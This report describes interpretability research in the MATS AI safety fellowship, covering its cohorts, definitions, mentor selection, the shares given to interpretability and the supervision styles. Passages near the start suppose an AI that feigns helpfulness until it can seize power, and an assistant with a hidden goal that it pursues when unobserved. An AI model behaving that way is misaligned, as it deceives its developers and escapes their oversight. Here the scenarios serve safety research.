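# Interpretability research in the MATS program across cohorts

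## What MATS is and how it has defined interpretability

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The name originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program pairs people new to the field with experienced researchers for about three months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London, and covers their housing and computing costs. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, has been one of its main research areas.

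MATS started in late 2021 and ran its early cohorts under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In its call for the Winter 2022 cohort, the program, then called SERI MATS, offered aspiring researchers seminars, a community and a research project with a mentor. It has since become an independent charity. In 2024, MATS described its mission as finding and training people to reduce the risks from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

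### Streams, phases and size

MATS is organized into streams, each made up of one mentor, or a few working together, and scholars who share their research agenda. (MATS long called its participants scholars and now calls them fellows; this report uses "scholar" for both.) Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad groups of streams, and later apply to particular streams. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the program's review of its fifth cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain that MATS picks its mentors first and then selects scholars to the mentors' specifications. So what counts as interpretability at MATS has depended heavily on its mentors.

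Early cohorts opened with a remote training phase. By Winter 2023-24, only Neel Nanda's scholars still had one, a month-long course ending in a research sprint. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The research phase is the core of the program and has lasted 10 to 12 weeks in recent cohorts. Scholars meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan and get unstuck. Scholars write a research plan by the middle of the phase and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

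MATS counts Summer 2022, with 31 scholars and 7 mentors, as its first full-scale program. The following winter had 58 scholars and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* page. The program stayed about the same size for the next year. MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists 60 scholars and 15 mentors, and its *Winter 2024* page, which covers Winter 2023-24, lists 63 and 20. The program then grew to 98 scholars and 57 mentors in Summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. For Summer 2026, MATS planned 120 scholars and 100 mentors, its largest cohort to that date.

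The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of scholars. Summer 2022 had more than four scholars per mentor, and the plan for Summer 2026 had 1.2. Part of this drop is probably due to large joint streams, in which many mentors share one application and supervise projects together.

In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and the Winter 2027 cohort will run for 12 weeks from 19 January. MATS published the dates and funding details for both cohorts but not the number of places. Applications for Summer 2027 will open on 17 December. MATS counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for Winter 2027.

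### Why look inside a model

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it performs well. Many different internal procedures can produce the same good answers on the training data, and developers don't choose by hand which one the network learns.

The description of Nanda's stream on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page applies this to safety. One model might have learned to be helpful, and another to act helpful until it can take power. As long as the second model keeps up the act, both give the same answers, so behavioural tests cannot separate them. They should still differ internally, because the second model has to represent something the first does not need, such as whether the moment to act has come. Lee Sharkey, another mentor on the page, wrote that for dangers like deception, understanding a model's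 thinking is probably one of the few ways to get assurance when the stakes are high.

Jessica Rumbelow, a mentor in Winter 2023-24, gave a more everyday version of the argument. A test can reveal only the behaviour that its examples provoke, and people are bad at thinking of every unusual case. But she was also sceptical of the most detailed kind of interpretability, and argued on MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* page that even a perfect description of every part of a network would not let anyone confidently predict how the whole behaves. Much of the disagreement among interpretability researchers is about how much detail an explanation needs before it is useful for safety, and whether more detail helps at all.

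### Activations, features, superposition and circuits

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The network uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. Most interpretability research is about working out what the activations represent and how the weights turn one set of activations into the next.

Suppose a small language model reads medical forms. One of its activations, *a*, is about +1 when the model has just read a blood pressure, about −1 when it has just read a US social security number, and about 0 otherwise. "This is a blood pressure" and "this is a social security number" are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Later layers can recover the first feature by computing max(0, *a*) and the second by computing max(0, −*a*).

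The model has stored two features in one activation. Researchers use the term superposition when a network represents more features than it has activations. It works here because no number has both features. If one did, +1 and −1 would cancel, and the later layers would receive 0 and could not detect either feature. Nanda used the same pair as an ideal case for superposition in an interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Two activations can hold four features in this way, as two opposed pairs. Larger networks can fit still more by giving features directions in activation space that are nearly at right angles, though this causes a little interference whenever several features are active together.

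Superposition makes a network harder to interpret. A researcher who looked at *a* alone would find that it responds to two unrelated things. Much of the research at MATS has therefore gone into methods such as sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features again.

Suppose an earlier part of the model detects the slash in "120/80" and increases *a*, and a later part makes "mmHg", the unit of blood pressure, more likely as the next word when *a* is positive. The chain from slash to feature to prediction is a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one task. A researcher can test this explanation by blocking the signal from the slash detector and checking whether "mmHg" becomes less likely.

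Such accounts can fail. Niels uit de Bos, a scholar in Winter 2023-24, and his mentor Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested three circuits from earlier papers and found that two of them diverged from the full model even on ordinary inputs for the task. The terms are also unsettled. Sharkey's list of possible projects for scholars included the question of what a feature is.

### Three strands and one question

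Around Winter 2023-24, MATS's website had separate pages for mechanistic, developmental and concept-based interpretability. The differences between the three are easiest to see on a single problem. Suppose a company has trained an assistant that behaves well in every test, and wants to know whether the assistant has a hidden goal that it would pursue if it believed nobody was checking.

Mechanistic interpretability means reverse engineering the algorithms that a network has learned. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Nanda's version strongly emphasises rigour, even when that means answering very narrow questions. A mechanistic researcher would look for a feature such as "this is a test" and trace which later computations use it. The researcher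 would hope to find a circuit that implements the rule "if this is a test, comply; otherwise do something else". Such a circuit would be strong evidence because it would explain the good behaviour and predict when it stops, but finding one takes a great deal of work. Erik Jenner, a mentor in the concept-based strand, judged at the time that research on circuits was still far from practical use.

Developmental interpretability is the study of when and how structures form during training. MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* page describes it as the agenda of Timaeus, a research organisation, and as based on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning machines. Jesse Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, was a MATS scholar in Winter 2022-23. The agenda grew out of conferences he helped organise after becoming interested in how AI systems develop.

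Two quantities do most of the work in the theory. One is the loss *L*, the average error of a solution. The other is the learning coefficient *λ*, which measures how complex the solution is, in the sense of how precisely the weights have to be set to reach it. With *n* training examples, Bayesian learning favours the kind of solution with the smallest value of roughly

*nL* + *λ* log *n*.

A crude solution might have higher loss and low *λ*, and an accurate one lower loss and high *λ*. When *n* is small, the Bayesian posterior can favor the crude solution because the penalty for complexity outweighs the gain in accuracy. But *n* grows faster than log *n*, so the posterior eventually shifts to the accurate solution in a phase transition, which can be abrupt. Developmental interpretability rests on the hypothesis that real networks also pass through such transitions during training, even though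 that training is not exactly Bayesian, and that researchers can detect them.

For the suspicious assistant, a developmental researcher would estimate the learning coefficient for copies of the model saved during training and look for a transition at which the model began to treat tests differently. If there was one, the developers would know which part of training to examine and might prevent the same thing next time. This works only if copies were saved, and a transition alone is not enough to show what the model has learned.

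Concept-based interpretability gives up some of this detail. It looks for high-level concepts in a model, and for ways of editing them, without explaining every circuit. Jenner called his version "high-level interpretability", which accepts less precise explanations in order to explain more complex behaviour. Stephen Casper, another mentor in the strand, proposed finding and editing a model's high-level goals, or removing its knowledge of an entire field such as bioengineering. To study the assistant, a researcher of this kind might compare its activations when it pursues the suspected goal and when it does not, extract the difference, and suppress it to see whether the behaviour changes. This could work on a large model long before anyone understood its circuits. However, the researcher has to guess the goal first, and the difference in activations may reflect something that merely tends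 to accompany the goal.

Garriga-Alonso's stream worked directly on a version of the hidden-goal problem. Its long-term aim was a procedure that, applied to any network, would find its objective or establish that it has none. His scholars combined mechanistic tools with probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where planning is easier to study than in a language model. MATS told applicants to the developmental stream that they could reuse their application to Nanda's stream if it was relevant, but warned that the two fields overlap but "they're not the same".

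### From separate pages to one method among several

The separate pages belong to Winter 2023-24 because Casper, Jenner, Rumbelow and Hoogland became mentors in that cohort. Rocket and colleagues list concept-based interpretability among the cohort's ten research agendas.

In 2024 MATS put all its interpretability work under a single heading, "AI Interpretability". The summary under that heading covers two questions. The mechanistic one is whether researchers can reverse engineer networks from their weights. The other, whether they can find structures corresponding to goals and alter them, is repeated almost word for word from the old concept-based page. MATS dropped the developmental question of how dangerous capabilities form during training.

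For Winter 2024-25, MATS made Interpretability one of five tracks, alongside Oversight & Control, Evaluations, Governance & Strategy, and Agency. None of the five mentors then listed under Interpretability came from Timaeus. Casper had moved to Evaluations and Jenner to Oversight & Control, so the track was closer to mechanistic interpretability than the previous heading had been.

By 2026 the track no longer existed, and interpretability now falls mainly within a track called Empirical. MATS defines this track by its method, which is running machine learning experiments to understand and improve the safety of models. It is the largest track and also includes evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm).

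The change most likely came between August 2025 and May 2026. MATS describes the Summer 2025 cohort as working within an "established five-track structure", which seems to mean the five subjects of the previous winter. When it opened applications for Autumn 2026 on 12 May, it announced Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building as new tracks, for a total of seven, so the Empirical track already existed. The earlier date is less certain because MATS does not name the Summer 2025 tracks, and they could instead be the five tracks that existed just before the two new ones. MATS also changed its advertising in this period. It invited Summer 2026 applicants to start a career in "AI alignment, interpretability, security, and governance", but left interpretability out of the equivalent list for Autumn 2026.

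Nanda's research had moved in the same direction. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and more hopeful about pragmatic approaches. Work in his 2026 stream starts with a safety problem and uses whatever tool suits it, which may be as simple as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This work fits better in a track defined by experiments than in one defined by looking inside networks.

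The boundaries of the field were unclear even when it had its own heading. In Summer 2024, all the mentors under "AI Interpretability" worked at least on the internals of models, but another mentor on the list thought that neither he nor Casper focused on interpretability narrowly defined. He also thought Nandi Schoots's projects were closer to the general science of deep learning. Yet Casper and Schoots both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

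The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, has a MATS stream that seeks a systematic, theoretically grounded way of "mechanistically explaining neural network behavior". It recruits scholars with a strong background in mathematics. The stream's subject is interpretability, perhaps of the most ambitious kind, but its method fits poorly in a track for people whose main tool is machine learning engineering.

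Any count of interpretability work at MATS therefore depends on how interpretability is defined. Rocket and colleagues counted 52% of the Winter 2023-24 final presentations as interpretability as a whole and 37% as mechanistic interpretability.

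## How large a share of mentors and scholars interpretability has had

Interpretability made up 44% of scholars' research at MATS in Winter 2023-24. MATS then decided to reduce it, and a year later 23% of scholars had an interpretability mentor. The share since then appears to have been about a quarter, though the figures are rougher.

### How MATS chooses mentors and divides up places

Before Winter 2024-25, MATS's leadership chose the mentors itself. Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form. For each one, the leadership considered how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, how experienced they were, what they would do without MATS's support, and how supporting them would affect the wider field. In Summer 2023, MATS turned down only about two of the people who expressed interest, so the mix of subjects in that cohort depended mostly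 on who came forward.

The leadership gave each scholar place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable, up to the number the mentor wanted. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth.

By Winter 2024-25 many more people wanted to mentor. MATS received 87 applications, which together asked for about 223 scholars, and it expected to take 80. It recruited a panel of 12 advisors from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and used the following process:

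1. Prospective mentors described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many scholars they could take.
2. Advisors rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors. Advisors could also recommend a number of scholars, say how confident they were and declare conflicts of interest.
3. MATS looked mainly at the average ratings, allowing for confidence and conflicts. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone rated 7 or higher. It also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.
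4. MATS assigned scholar places using the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from scholars and from its own research managers.
5. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It ended up with 77 scholars.

MATS had the most freedom to shape the mix of subjects when choosing among applicants rated between 5 and 7. For example, it could reject an interpretability researcher who averaged 6.5 and accept a researcher in a neglected area who averaged 6. If the interpretability researcher had averaged 7.5, MATS would have accepted both under its rule of thumb. MATS wanted this freedom partly to correct for biases in its panel.

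### The share in each cohort

The available figures count several different things:

| Cohort | Share | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | about 20% | Final projects on mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023-24 | 44% | Scholar research on any kind of interpretability |
| Winter 2023-24 | 52% | Final talks featuring any kind of interpretability |
| Winter 2023-24 | 37% | Final talks featuring mechanistic interpretability |
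| Summer 2024 | 35% | Scholar research on any kind of interpretability, as planned |
| Winter 2024-25 | 28% | Applicants to be mentors (24 of 86) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 18% | Accepted mentors (7 of 38) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 23% | Scholars, by their mentor's track (18 of 77) |
| Probably Winter 2026 | about 26% | Mentors or scholars (unclear which) |
| Summer 2026 | 24% | Streams in the Empirical track (8 of 34), without Neel Nanda's |

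The Summer 2023 figure is best compared with the 37% for the following winter, since both cover only mechanistic work presented at the end of the program, and by that measure the share nearly doubled in one cohort. Interpretability's total share in Summer 2023 was probably above 20%, because MATS lists activation engineering (editing a model's activations to change its behaviour) separately.

For Winter 2023-24, the figure for talks is probably higher than the figure for research because a talk could feature interpretability alongside something else.

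The cut planned for Summer 2024 was only to interpretability's share of scholars. A 44% share of the 63 scholars in Winter 2023-24 would be about 28 people, and a 35% share of the roughly 90 scholars in Summer 2024 would be about 32. The number of interpretability scholars fell only in Winter 2024-25, to 18.

### Why counting mentors can mislead

One mentor in Summer 2024 used the public list to check whether MATS had really cut back on interpretability. He counted 11 interpretability mentors of 39 (28%), compared with roughly 8 of 23 (35%) in the previous cohort. Nanda replied that the number of scholars was a much better measure, since he alone had taken ten in the winter.

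Those ten scholars were 16% of the Winter 2023-24 cohort, while Nanda was only 4% of its mentors. If MATS had replaced him with two interpretability mentors who took two scholars each, interpretability's share of mentors would have risen from 35% (8 of 23) to 38% (9 of 24). But it would have lost six scholars, and its share of scholars would have fallen from 44% to about 39%.

### Winter 2024-25 in detail

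The Winter 2024-25 cohort has the fullest figures. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 people who applied to mentor in interpretability, or 29%. Across all tracks, it accepted 38 of 86, or 44%. (The track figures add up to one fewer than the 87 applications.) Excluding interpretability, it accepted 31 of 62, or 50%.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
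| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight & control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

So interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. At the overall rate, it would have had 10 or 11 mentors.

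However, the interpretability mentors who were accepted had more scholars each than mentors in any other track. Together they had 18 scholars, or 23% of the cohort. At the cohort average of two per mentor, they would have had about 14, or 18%. This is possibly because the low acceptance rate left only highly rated mentors, and MATS gave more places to mentors with high ratings. They may also have asked for more scholars.

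The low acceptance rate was at least partly intentional. MATS says that in this cohort it "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio", with less interpretability and more work on evaluations and on oversight and control. But if MATS kept to its rule of thumb, none of the 17 interpretability applicants it rejected had an average rating of 7 or more. A wish for diversity could then have decided only the cases between 5 and 7, with the advisors' ratings deciding the rest.

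### Was the cut a good idea?

MATS announced in 2024 that it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability, which it considered over-represented in the Winter 2023-24 cohort. It wanted more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Oversight and control grew the most, from 17% of scholar research in Winter 2023-24 to 31% of scholars a year later. Evaluations grew from 18% to 22%.

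The main argument for cutting interpretability's share is MATS's size. MATS had about 60 scholars in a cohort, and estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers in total. With two cohorts a year and 44% of scholars in interpretability, the program would train about 53 interpretability researchers annually, more than a tenth of the field. Some of them already worked in AI safety and others would leave, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, MATS worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could steer the field unintentionally.

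MATS also treats its mentors as a portfolio of bets, some of which will fail. The value of adding a mentor therefore depends on the mentors it already has, and a ninth interpretability mentor probably adds less than a first mentor in another promising area.

The concern about steering the field doesn't justify the cut on its own, because moving places to control also steers it. The cut is justified only if interpretability had too many people, which depends on how useful the research is.

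The main argument against the cut is that interpretability was the most popular subject among both applicants and potential mentors, according to MATS data on the interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25. A subject with more applicants should also have more good ones, so limiting its share could mean rejecting people who are stronger than some of those accepted in other areas.

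How much weight to give interpretability's popularity depends on why it was popular. If researchers had compared the options and concluded that it was the best way to reduce risk, MATS was overriding a lot of informed opinion. If they chose it because it was easy to enter or enjoyable, its popularity is weak evidence of its value. Popularity can even be a reason to spend less on a subject. One of MATS's criteria was whether a mentor could already find junior researchers through a university or an employer, because MATS would add less if so.

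### An earlier complaint about quick feedback

Some critics thought MATS had the wrong priorities even before interpretability's share of the program peaked. About a third of the Summer 2023 projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. One reader of MATS's review of that cohort took this as a sign that the program favoured work with clear feedback and legible results over more speculative and neglected agendas.

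Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, disagreed. He said MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, meaning research that assumes advanced AI will resemble today's systems. He thought projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. He also pointed out that the cohort had supported less established work, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and cooperative AI. He added that the choice of mentors depended partly on what funders wanted, and that MATS was looking for other funders so it could make more speculative bets.

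Another commenter asked what the shares should have been. The critic, who was not very confident, suggested half the actual shares or even less, especially for evaluations. For mechanistic interpretability, that would have meant about 10% of projects.

The 2024 cut to interpretability did little to address this complaint, because MATS gave more places to evaluations, which the critic had most wanted to shrink, and to control, which is also largely experimental. Agency, the track that included agent foundations, had 13% of scholars in Winter 2024-25.

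### The dispute over unnamed advisors

MATS at first published only statistics about its advisors. Six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, the same number as worked on control or red-teaming. Five worked on mechanistic interpretability and five on concept-based interpretability, so at least four did both.

One reader objected that such statistics were almost useless for judging the panel, because knowing that an advisor has worked at an AI company or is interested in control helps little in assessing that person's judgement. The reader wanted names so that somebody would be accountable. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals. The reader answered that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and suggested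 letting advisors choose whether to be named.

MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, including Nanda and Lee Sharkey, and said the other two had asked to stay anonymous. Nanda and Sharkey had both led interpretability streams at MATS, so it would be hard to argue that people outside the field had pushed interpretability out. Advisors also had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

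The names still don't explain why so few interpretability applicants got in. Specialists might rate their own field generously because they believe in it, or harshly because they can see the weaknesses in a proposal. MATS kept the individual ratings private, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants had low scores and how many were rejected because MATS wanted a more diverse cohort.

### Shares since 2025

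MATS reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for Summer 2025, but its page for the cohort does not break down applicants, mentors or scholars by subject.

Kidd gave a more recent breakdown in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said the "current program" was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control, with the rest in agency, governance and security. He probably meant the Winter 2026 cohort, since his *Talks & Presentations* page lists the interview as released on 4 January 2026. The interviewer had asked about mentors, but Kidd did not say whether his figures counted mentors or scholars. Interpretability's share was higher than in Winter 2024-25 either way, by about 8 percentage points if he meant mentors (up from 18%) and about 3 if he meant scholars (up from 23%).

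Kidd also said that the selection committee now had 20 to 40 members and that its ratings were the main influence on the mix of subjects. MATS still added some mentors for diversity.

The figure for Summer 2026 comes from *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a MATS analysis of that cohort's admissions. It covers 34 streams in the Empirical track and classes eight as interpretability, including Team Shard, which it also counts under control and oversight. It leaves out Nanda's stream because he selects scholars separately. Adding his would make nine of 35, or 26%. Streams can differ a great deal in size, so counting them has the same weakness as counting mentors.

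Applicant demand for interpretability was still high. In MATS's analysis, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams, or about 76 per stream. The 13 control and oversight streams had 627 applicants, or about 48 each. Interpretability streams listed 7% of their applicants as people they wanted, compared with 9% for control and oversight.

Large joint streams make the share harder to measure. MATS's summer 2026 page describes a "megastream" whose mentors work on model internals as well as control, oversight, security and other subjects. Scholars are matched to projects after they join, so we can't tell from a count of streams how many scholars end up doing interpretability.

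MATS's track figures don't show interpretability's share either. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 126 offers, 107 of them to people who had chosen the Empirical track, but that track includes much more than interpretability. Applicants could also choose several tracks, so the offers listed under the five tracks add up to 186. Working out interpretability's share now means classifying the projects one by one.

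## Who led the streams and how they chose and supervised scholars

Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey have mentored interpretability scholars at MATS since Winter 2022-23. SERI MATS named only Nanda when it advertised that cohort in October 2022, but MATS later listed both as returning mentors from it. Most of the other interpretability mentors joined in Winter 2023-24 or later.

The table below gives each mentor's employer at the time. "Probably" marks details that MATS gives only for another date or without a date. The table omits Alex Turner, whose scholars also worked on model internals, because MATS listed him under Agency in Winter 2024-25.

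| Cohort | Mentors (employer) | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2022-23 | Neel Nanda (independent), Lee Sharkey (probably Conjecture) | |
| Summer 2023 | Nanda, Sharkey | Employers not confirmed |
| Winter 2023-24 | Nanda (probably Google DeepMind), Sharkey (probably Apollo Research), Adrià Garriga-Alonso (probably FAR AI), Jesse Hoogland (Timaeus), Daniel Murfet (University of Melbourne), Erik Jenner (probably UC Berkeley), Stephen Casper (MIT), Jessica Rumbelow (Leap Labs) | |
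| Summer 2024 | Probably Nanda, Sharkey, Garriga-Alonso, Casper and Nandi Schoots | No official list of streams; employers not confirmed |
| Winter 2024-25 | Nanda and Arthur Conmy (Google DeepMind), Sharkey (Apollo Research), Garriga-Alonso (FAR AI), Nina Panickssery (Anthropic), probably Hidenori Tanaka (Harvard and NTT Research) | At least one mentor missing |
| Summer 2025 | Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Other mentors not confirmed |
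| Winter 2026 | Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Other mentors not confirmed |
| Summer 2026 | Nanda (Google DeepMind), Conmy (Anthropic) | Incomplete |
| Cohort not stated | Hoogland and Murfet (Timaeus), Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq (Goodfire), Jacob Steinhardt, Neil Chowdhury and Sarah Schwettmann (Transluce) | |

Conjecture, Apollo Research, FAR AI, Leap Labs, Goodfire and Transluce work on AI safety or interpretability. Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently when Filan (2023) interviewed him in the winter of his first cohort.

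Some of the other entries rest on indirect evidence. For Summer 2024, MATS lists papers that scholars co-wrote with Nanda, Sharkey and Garriga-Alonso. Tanaka was probably in the Winter 2024-25 cohort, because he appears on a MATS page with the five interpretability mentors it named for that winter. MATS accepted seven, so at least one is still unidentified. The Goodfire stream must be more recent, because Sharkey and Bushnaq were both still at Apollo when Sharkey and colleagues published their review of the field in January 2025. The Timaeus entry in the last row also dates from 2025 or later, because Murfet left Melbourne in early 2025.

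### How Nanda chooses scholars

Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, according to MATS. His stream has an earlier deadline than the others, and he relies on research tasks where most mentors rely on written answers and interviews. For Winter 2026, the process went as follows:

1. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary of what they had found. General study beforehand did not count.
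2. About 32 people joined a paid, five-week online program called the exploration phase. For the first three weeks they studied part-time, went to talks and tried out small projects with each other.
3. They spent the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda picked his scholars largely on the results.
4. About eight people went on to the 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper.

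Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. It states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. He prefers a small claim with solid support to a fascinating one that the applicant is far too confident about. He encourages applicants to use language models because he wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they would have in practice. The MATS general application bans language models unless a particular test allows them.

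The process has changed only a little since Winter 2023-24, when the task took about 10 hours and had a 16-hour limit. Nanda admitted 30 people to the training phase that winter, and 10 of them (33%) continued. In Winter 2026 the target was about 8 of 32 (25%). These rates exclude the people he rejected at the first stage.

A clearer improvement is that everyone in the online phase now gets a stipend. In Winter 2023-24, only 24 trainees got one because funding was short, so at least six of the 30 candidates took part unpaid.

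The latest round with published numbers is Summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) again listed about 32 places in the online phase and about 8 in the research phase. The online phase ran from 2 February to 6 March and the research phase from 1 June to 21 August.

### What a sprint can measure

An application shows what someone can do alone in 12 to 20 hours, much of which depends on what they already knew. Nanda can only partly correct for this. The sprint is a better measure of how fast candidates learn, because it follows three weeks in which they all had access to the same talks and advice.

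The two-week sprint also lasts long enough for a project to go wrong. A pair may find that their first result came from a bug, or that their question has a boring answer, and have to decide whether to continue. A 12-hour project often ends before that point. An individual application also cannot show whether someone works well with a partner, which matters because Nanda's scholars write their papers in pairs. In Winter 2023-24, the successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so the sprint tested the partnership and the project as well as the people.

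The sprint has its own weaknesses. Each partner's contribution is hard to judge, and a good candidate may happen to choose a problem that yields little. Nanda calls his assessment of applications "super noisy", and with eight places for 32 people, some decisions are probably close.

Still, the process admits people whom selection by CV would probably miss. In MATS 8.0, the Summer 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight scholars had done very little mechanistic interpretability before.

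### What happens to the others

Most people in the exploration phase do not get a place with Nanda. In MATS 8.0, five of those not selected found other mentors in the same cohort because they had taken part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. If that round also had about 32 candidates, about 24 were not selected, so roughly a fifth of those found another mentor and a third or more got help with a paper. The two groups may overlap. Unsuccessful candidates can apply again.

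Conmy has made the sprint a second route into MATS. On MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, he says he will interview participants whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. This saves both sides some effort, because the candidates have just done two weeks of relevant research. He most values fast execution, which he finds harder to teach than good direction, and a sprint is a reasonable test of it.

### Other ways to select and supervise

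The other mentors mostly asked for less work up front:

| Stream | What applicants did | Regular meetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda, Winter 2026 | Research task of 12 to 20 hours, then the exploration phase | 1.5 hours a week with each pair |
| Sharkey, at Apollo | Project proposal | 1 hour a week |
| Timaeus, Winter 2023-24 | Research task of 10 to 16 hours | Weekly group meeting with Murfet, more frequent one-to-ones with Hoogland |
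| Jenner, Winter 2023-24 | Two long answers, about two hours each | 1 hour a week with each scholar, plus team meetings |
| Casper, Winter 2023-24 | Two answers of about 250 words, interviews for some | Ideally two or three a week |
| Rumbelow, Winter 2023-24 | One or two open questions, two hours at most, possible interview | At least one a week |
| Conmy, Summer 2026 | Interviews for people from Nanda's sprint | 1 hour a week as a group, plus extra meetings as needed |

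Sharkey asked applicants for a proposal because he thinks mentorship works best when scholars are driven to pursue their own project. He guessed that originality would neither help nor hurt an applicant's chances overall. He was most excited by people who could come up with good directions themselves, but he thought most applicants would be worse than he was at finding directions that interested him. His weekly meetings were mainly for updates and light steering, and he usually answered messages within a day.

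Casper's questions tested judgement about the field. Besides a project proposal, MATS asked his applicants to critique an active area of AI safety research by identifying a gap between its assumptions or methods and what safety would require when the stakes are high, and to suggest how to close it. Someone can be very good at experiments without ever considering such gaps. But a 250-word answer is little evidence that an applicant can run experiments, which may be why Casper also interviewed some of them.

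He expected a lot of contact afterwards. Scholars were to read and take notes on related papers every day, and to ask for help after being stuck for about 30 minutes.

Timaeus openly modelled its application task on Nanda's. Applicants investigated a small open problem in developmental interpretability, and MATS told them that they did not have to solve it or even make much progress. The stream later moved towards more conventional evidence. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page asks for research experience and says the mentors will look for publications by default. Scholars usually work in a team of three to five, with a weekly team meeting and a one-to-one at least every other week.

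Sharkey's requirements rose too. At Apollo he had chosen people with varied strengths, some outstanding in one respect and others good all round. On MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* page, the mentors ask for some earlier work in mechanistic interpretability or a very similar field, though they may make exceptions. This is understandable in a field that has matured, but it makes these streams harder for beginners to enter. Nanda still requires no experience in interpretability, which his long task makes possible. Sharkey has kept his view on motivation, and he and his scholars now agree on a project together.

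Supervision varies a great deal between mentors. According to MATS's *Transluce* page, the Transluce mentors offer more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week and look for strong engineers or researchers who can start quickly. Nanda can supervise eight scholars in six hours of meetings a week because he sees them in pairs. He describes his main contribution as research taste: choosing a good problem, designing a clean experiment and knowing when to give up on an idea. A mentor can pass on these judgements quickly in a meeting, even though they take years to learn. He warns applicants that he expects independence and can be blunt.

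Practice varied similarly across MATS as a whole. In Summer 2023, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. In Winter 2023-24, the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them.

### Are the costs worth it?

Nanda's first stage takes about 12 hours of unpaid work, including for the people he rejects. MATS says most people finished the general application for Summer 2026 in one to two hours, although later stages take more time. One applicant for Summer 2024 spent 31 hours applying, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, but was unusually successful, with interviews with 12 mentors and five offers.

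Nanda's main defence is that the task lets him judge potential instead of credentials. The same applicant's experience supports this. They thought machine learning research related to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience, and the mentors who interviewed them asked mostly about two research projects on their CV, which would have left a newcomer with little to discuss.

The task also helps applicants find out whether they like the job, since it closely resembles it. Nanda says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research.

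But a selection process this long also favors applicants with free time. Nanda acknowledges that people with full-time jobs may struggle with the exploration phase. Most of its events are in the early evening in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. He also warns that some people find the competition very stressful.

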